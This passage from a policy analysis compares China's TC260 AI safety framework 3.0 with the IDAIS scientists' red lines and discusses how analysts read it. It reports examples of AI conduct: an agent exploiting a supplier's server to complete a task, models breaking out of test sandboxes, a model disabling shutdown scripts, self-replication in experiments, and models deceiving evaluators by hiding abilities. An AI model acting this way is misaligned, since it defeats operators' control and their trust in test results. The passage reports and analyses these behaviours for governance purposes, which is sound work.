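Like the committee's spring report, the section on agents lists planning, memory and action as sources of risk, but it replaces perception with identity and permissions. TC260 focuses here mostly on attackers and mistakes. Someone might steal an agent's login credentials, feed it false information through a tool or tamper with its memory. These problems differ from an agent resisting its operators, but they can have the same result. Giving an agent more permissions than it needs can increase the damage it does, whether it is hijacked or disobedient.

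Perception appears instead among the risks of embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Here *shikong* again means malfunction. A warehouse robot might misread its surroundings, collide with another robot and set off a chain of failures across the fleet.

The treatment of cyberattacks has changed more. TC260 warns that an attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build autonomous cyber weapons that spread. It adds that defences based on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code could fail, because AI-driven attacks adapt.

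Item 2.2.3(c) covers a different danger, a cyberattack that no person ordered. An agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms an "intention" to attack and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 warns that in a severe case this could cause a large-scale incident without any advance sign. The risk does not depend on the agent having intentions. For example, if a company asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website and the site blocks it, the agent might exploit a weakness in the supplier's server to get the data, because this completes the task.

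Screening requests and tracing users, which are measures against misuse, would do little in this case because the user asked an ordinary question about prices and wanted nothing illegal. In a second box, TC260 identifies the safeguards that matter more: limits on the model's behaviour, isolation in a sandbox and real-time monitoring. When these are inadequate, an agent with access to networks, files and programs can act directly on faulty reasoning. TC260 says that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

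The framework thus lists break-outs from tests twice, as a fault of the model and as a threat to cybersecurity. The overlap is reasonable because the developer has to fix the model and network operators have to defend against it. But it could cause confusion after an incident if each side thinks the problem is the other's responsibility.

### Closed and open models

TC260 also compares the weaknesses of closed and open models in item 2.1.1(b). The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. For open models, TC260 adds to the familiar problem of removable safeguards that the developer cannot repair every copy. This is especially relevant to loss of control. If researchers discover that a closed model disables shutdown scripts, its developer can correct the model on its own servers, but if the model is open, thousands of downloaded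 copies may keep the fault.

Framework 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety and supply chains, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), which excerpts a state television interview with Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. In a longer transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says in a question that the framework draws "red lines" by prohibiting certain conduct in downloading and using open models. These red lines limit what people do with models, not what an AI system itself may be able to do.

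### From guidance to tests

Like its predecessors, Framework 3.0 is not binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies and says companies can win users' trust by following it. Trust is a fairly weak incentive to address frontier risks, because users can notice a chatbot's bad answers but cannot see whether a developer tested an unreleased model for deception.

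A 2025 revision of China's Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China. AI Safety in China also reported that two state media articles in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive AI law as premature or too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Any binding rules on loss of control are therefore more likely to come through narrower regulations, or through standards that regulators use in official procedures. Sheehan and Singer had already described the second framework as a standards roadmap.

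Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the officials involved in the third edition, describes a possible testing system with three layers in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. The tests would change as the technology develops. Outside verification would improve testing for loss of control, since a developer under commercial pressure has little reason to look hard for behaviour that might delay a release.

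The same report shows that much of this is still missing. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He does not mention tests for deception, hidden abilities or resistance to shutdown. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests that industry bodies should collect cases, share incident information and develop standards, some of which could become national standards.

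To turn item 2.1.1(d) into such a standard, the drafters would need a test that an assessor can run and a criterion for passing it. This is harder than counting forbidden answers because a model may pass by hiding its abilities. An assessor could compare the model's results when it appears to detect a test with its results when it does not, or retrain it on the task and check whether its score jumps. Both methods require much deeper access to the model than checking a sample of its answers, as providers do under GB/T 45654-2025.

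## How the documents compare with the IDAIS statements and how analysts read them

A group of Chinese and Western scientists began calling for a ban on AI models deceiving their evaluators two and a half years before TC260 listed such deception in Framework 3.0. The group meets as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks on extreme AI risks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, supports the talks. Prominent Chinese scientists signed the IDAIS statements, so the differences between those statements and TC260's documents do not simply reflect a divide between Chinese and Western opinion.

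### The four dialogues

Andrew Yao, dean of the College of AI at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He signed the first three statements, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, helped convene the third meeting. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI and chaired the expert committee that issued China's AI governance principles in 2019. All three co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems.

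The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines, meaning things no AI system should ever do or be able to do, and to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They proposed five such lines in Beijing the following March.

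The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with enforcement. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a proposal for emergency agreements under which national safety authorities would work together to register models and respond to incidents. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body could set verification standards, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

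In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned their attention to AI systems that already showed some ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. They called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design. As of March 2026, Shanghai was the most recent past meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

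### The red lines and the frameworks

All five Beijing red lines have some counterpart in TC260's documents, though not always in the same edition:

| Beijing red line | Closest wording from TC260 |
|---|---|
| No AI copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Self-replication in TC260-003 and Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0; recursive self-improvement in the preface of 3.0 |
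| No AI unduly increases its own power and influence | Seeking external power in 1.0 and 2.0; taking permissions and outside resources in 3.0 |
| No AI substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles in 1.0 and 2.0 |
| No AI carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | Automated cyber weapons in 1.0; an agent that attacks without orders in 3.0 |
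| No AI consistently misleads its designers or regulators about the other four | Deception in TC260-003; deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities in 3.0 |

The red line on replication in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also covers an AI that creates a new system as capable as itself. The statement allows developers to use AI to build its successor if people approve and take part. TC260 sets no such condition. In the preface to Framework 3.0, it describes recursive self-improvement as a trend that needs attention and vigilance, but does not specify how much of that work developers may hand over to AI.

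The line is also strict because it prohibits the ability to self-replicate without approval, even if a system never uses it. AI Safety in China describes an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 models a reason to replicate, such as a cut in the resources they ran on. Over half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. If the ability is as common as the experiment suggests, a literal ban would already apply to many current systems, and its supporters would have to say what should happen to those systems.

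TC260's latest wording on power-seeking is more practical than the IDAIS wording. Records usually show whether a model took a permission that nobody gave it, but people can disagree for a long time about whether an AI has increased its influence "unduly".

The TC260 and IDAIS texts match closely on weapons, though TC260's is somewhat broader because it includes missiles and covers acquiring and using weapons as well as designing them. Both texts also require a comparison with what people could do without AI, since a chatbot that only repeats a school chemistry textbook gives little extra help.

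The red line on cyberattacks covers an AI that can "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", as quoted by Silicon UK. A model that writes malware for a criminal to launch would not cross it, although TC260 has warned about that kind of misuse since 2024. The agent in Framework 3.0 that attacks a system on its own initiative is a much better match. TC260 doesn't require serious damage, so it counts a model that breaks out of a test and enters a real company's server as a risk even if the model does nothing there.

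The IDAIS red line on deception covers only deception about the other four dangers. A model that concealed its poor results in medical diagnosis would fit TC260's description without crossing the line. The other four lines depend on this one, because nobody can confirm that a model is unable to replicate if it can reliably fake the test. The loss-of-control items in Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 had no similar safeguard against faked tests.

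### Prohibitions and advice

Similar lists of dangers can lead to very different obligations. If a developer suspected that its new model could copy itself to outside servers, the Venice proposal would require it to convince a national authority that the model will not do so, and other countries could check that the authority was doing its job. TC260's frameworks describe the danger and give some advice on testing, but the developer can release the model without showing anyone the results of a replication test.

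The scientists' proposals have no legal force of their own, but TC260 can turn a recommendation into a standard that Chinese regulators use. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

Some Chinese proposals from outside TC260 are closer to the scientists' position. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the central government to have the power to suspend the development of especially dangerous AI. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The newsletter also covers an expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. The experts call for international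 emergency protocols that could halt risky experiments and the deployment of models. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions do not address AI safety, and concludes that experts are driving the subject there more than political leaders are.

### Did the scientists influence TC260?

TC260's draft of October 2023 mentioned deception and biological weapons five months before the Beijing statement, and the finished TC260-003 had versions of most of the statement's red lines by February 2024, so the committee did not simply copy them from the statement. Framework 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, which is too soon for the meeting to have shaped it.

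Two additions in Framework 1.0 are better candidates for influence from the dialogues. Power-seeking appears there for the first time, six months after the Beijing statement. Registration above a capability threshold, which the scientists had proposed at Ditchley, is also new. Both have other possible sources. The United States introduced reporting rules for models above a computing threshold in October 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, including work on evaluating "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. Framework 1.0 lists both, but self-awareness is not among the red lines, so for that item at least, Chinese technical research looks like a more likely source than the dialogues.

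The principle of human control in Framework 2.0 also has an older official source, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which said that AI should always remain under human control. The Shanghai dialogue took place less than two months before Framework 2.0 appeared, so it probably could only have reinforced the idea.

Some institutions were involved in both IDAIS and TC260's work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the participants and signatories in Venice included people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Zhipu AI, both of which had helped draft TC260-003. Sheehan and Singer found leading research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, in the acknowledgments of Framework 2.0. These are large organizations, so the people who attend a dialogue on extreme risks may never meet the colleagues who work on standards.

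FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the red lines directly to senior Chinese officials on the second day in Beijing, and that the officials expressed enthusiasm. This account comes from the dialogue's supporters, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. A July 2024 article by the state news agency Xinhua, summarized by Concordia AI, is better evidence that the ideas were circulating. It warned of agents that deceive people and escape control, and it cited the paper by Bengio and colleagues. Framework 1.0 followed less than two months later.

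Geopolitechs is generally sceptical about such channels and finds that many academic debates on AI governance seem to have had little influence on policy. The scientists have since gained a more formal position through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. On present evidence, TC260 and the IDAIS scientists drew on much of the same research and some of the same institutions, but no specific clause can be confidently traced to a dialogue.

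### Concordia AI's reading and its own framework

Much of what English-language readers know about these documents comes from Concordia AI, which describes itself as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI is also a member of TC260's working group, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, argued for international agreement on red lines at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. It therefore has an interest in finding that Chinese institutions take frontier risks seriously.

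Concordia AI credited Framework 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", but found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at them. The pairings in the framework's closing table support this criticism. Concordia AI did see value in the framework's calls for research on explaining AI decisions, for tracking of safety incidents and for international standards. Its *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, still focused on current harms.

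Concordia AI was more hopeful about TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide, which covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades incidents on four levels. Concordia AI argues that the guide's response teams, drills and duty to report significant incidents to regulators will build capacity that companies could later use for frontier risks. This is a fair point about organization, since a team that has practised suspending a chatbot will be quicker to suspend a dangerous agent, as long as it notices the danger and the agent can still be suspended.

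Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also written a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025), which goes further than TC260's documents and sets explicit thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning that a model is acquiring a dangerous capability, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. By contrast, Sheehan and Singer call the grading scheme in TC260's second framework "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

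The thresholds are more useful because researchers have tested models against them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), a technical report, covers cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Four of these correspond to parts of the Beijing red lines, but manipulation has no red line of its own. Compliance is voluntary here too, and the Shanghai laboratory develops models itself, so outside testers would need to confirm that it applies the thresholds strictly to its own work.

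Concordia AI also runs a risk-monitoring platform. In August 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

### Who the frameworks are for

Sheehan and Singer largely reject the idea that TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly to impress foreigners. If it had, the framework's warnings would reveal little about what Chinese officials plan to do. Sheehan and Singer point out that the first framework had already led to domestic standards, including rules for labelling AI-generated content. The CAC also released the second edition during China's Cybersecurity Week, which they call a "thoroughly domestic event". China used the UN General Assembly a week later to present a different AI initiative.

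They acknowledge that both editions have an official English translation and that parts of the text call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats. But they conclude that the framework serves abroad mainly as an example of a Chinese approach and does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

The case is less clear for Framework 3.0. TC260 again chose Cybersecurity Week for the release, but it published the Chinese and English texts in a single document and named an international organization in its principles. The release also came shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and Concordia AI headlined its analysis "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The text could serve both purposes, since the long appendix on managing agents seems unlikely to have been written for diplomats, but the call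 for norms on catastrophic risks would suit them.

The fact that the warnings address a domestic audience does not prove that they are sincere or important either. A ministry can agree with a passage about AI seizing control and still focus on regulating chatbots.

### How much weight the warnings deserve

The record of binding regulation is the best evidence for caution. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content is the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They also judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. TC260's own national standard for generative AI fits this account, since it includes detailed tests for forbidden content.

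Official warnings about actual products have a similar emphasis. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the warnings issued after the agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. CNCERT, the emergency response centre that had organized the drafting of Framework 2.0, warned users about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins and misunderstood requests. The Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" and warned that the agent could spread misinformation. These are ordinary security problems. But an agency that warns the public about a product has to start with the flaws users will meet immediately, so its silence on escape from human control is weak evidence about its long-term concerns.

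The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, offers a more direct challenge. In November 2025 it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It judged that loss of control linked to human-level general AI would be very harmful, but gave it a "medium-low priority" because it was unlikely soon and the technology was immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

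CAICT's method tends to push such risks down the list. But low likelihood alone doesn't justify low priority, because a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as an accident that is certain to kill 10,000. Immature technology is a good reason to delay a detailed standard, but not to delay research, which has to come before the danger does. The ranking also applies to self-aware, human-level AI. CAICT lists "alignment resistance" as a separate frontier risk, which is closer to the behaviour TC260 described ten months later as already occurring in current models. CAICT answers to a different ministry from the CAC, and its view is not TC260's.

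China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but warns that the Party's goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese standard may count a chatbot's refusal to discuss political history as safety, though this protects nobody from a rogue system. That is a good reason to check what each test measures before counting it as progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the concern about loss of control, because a party determined to keep power has its own motive to prevent it. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control".

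Doubts about China's intentions matter more for the international half of the IDAIS programme. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is largely unwilling to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety. US policy is also an obstacle. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. TC260's standards do not require the two governments to trust each other, so they could advance even if plans for international verification do not.

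Chinese policy may also be less settled than either side of this argument assumes. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), a speaker says that AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Such indecision would explain why TC260 describes loss of control in increasingly concrete terms while the tests companies must pass still don't cover it.
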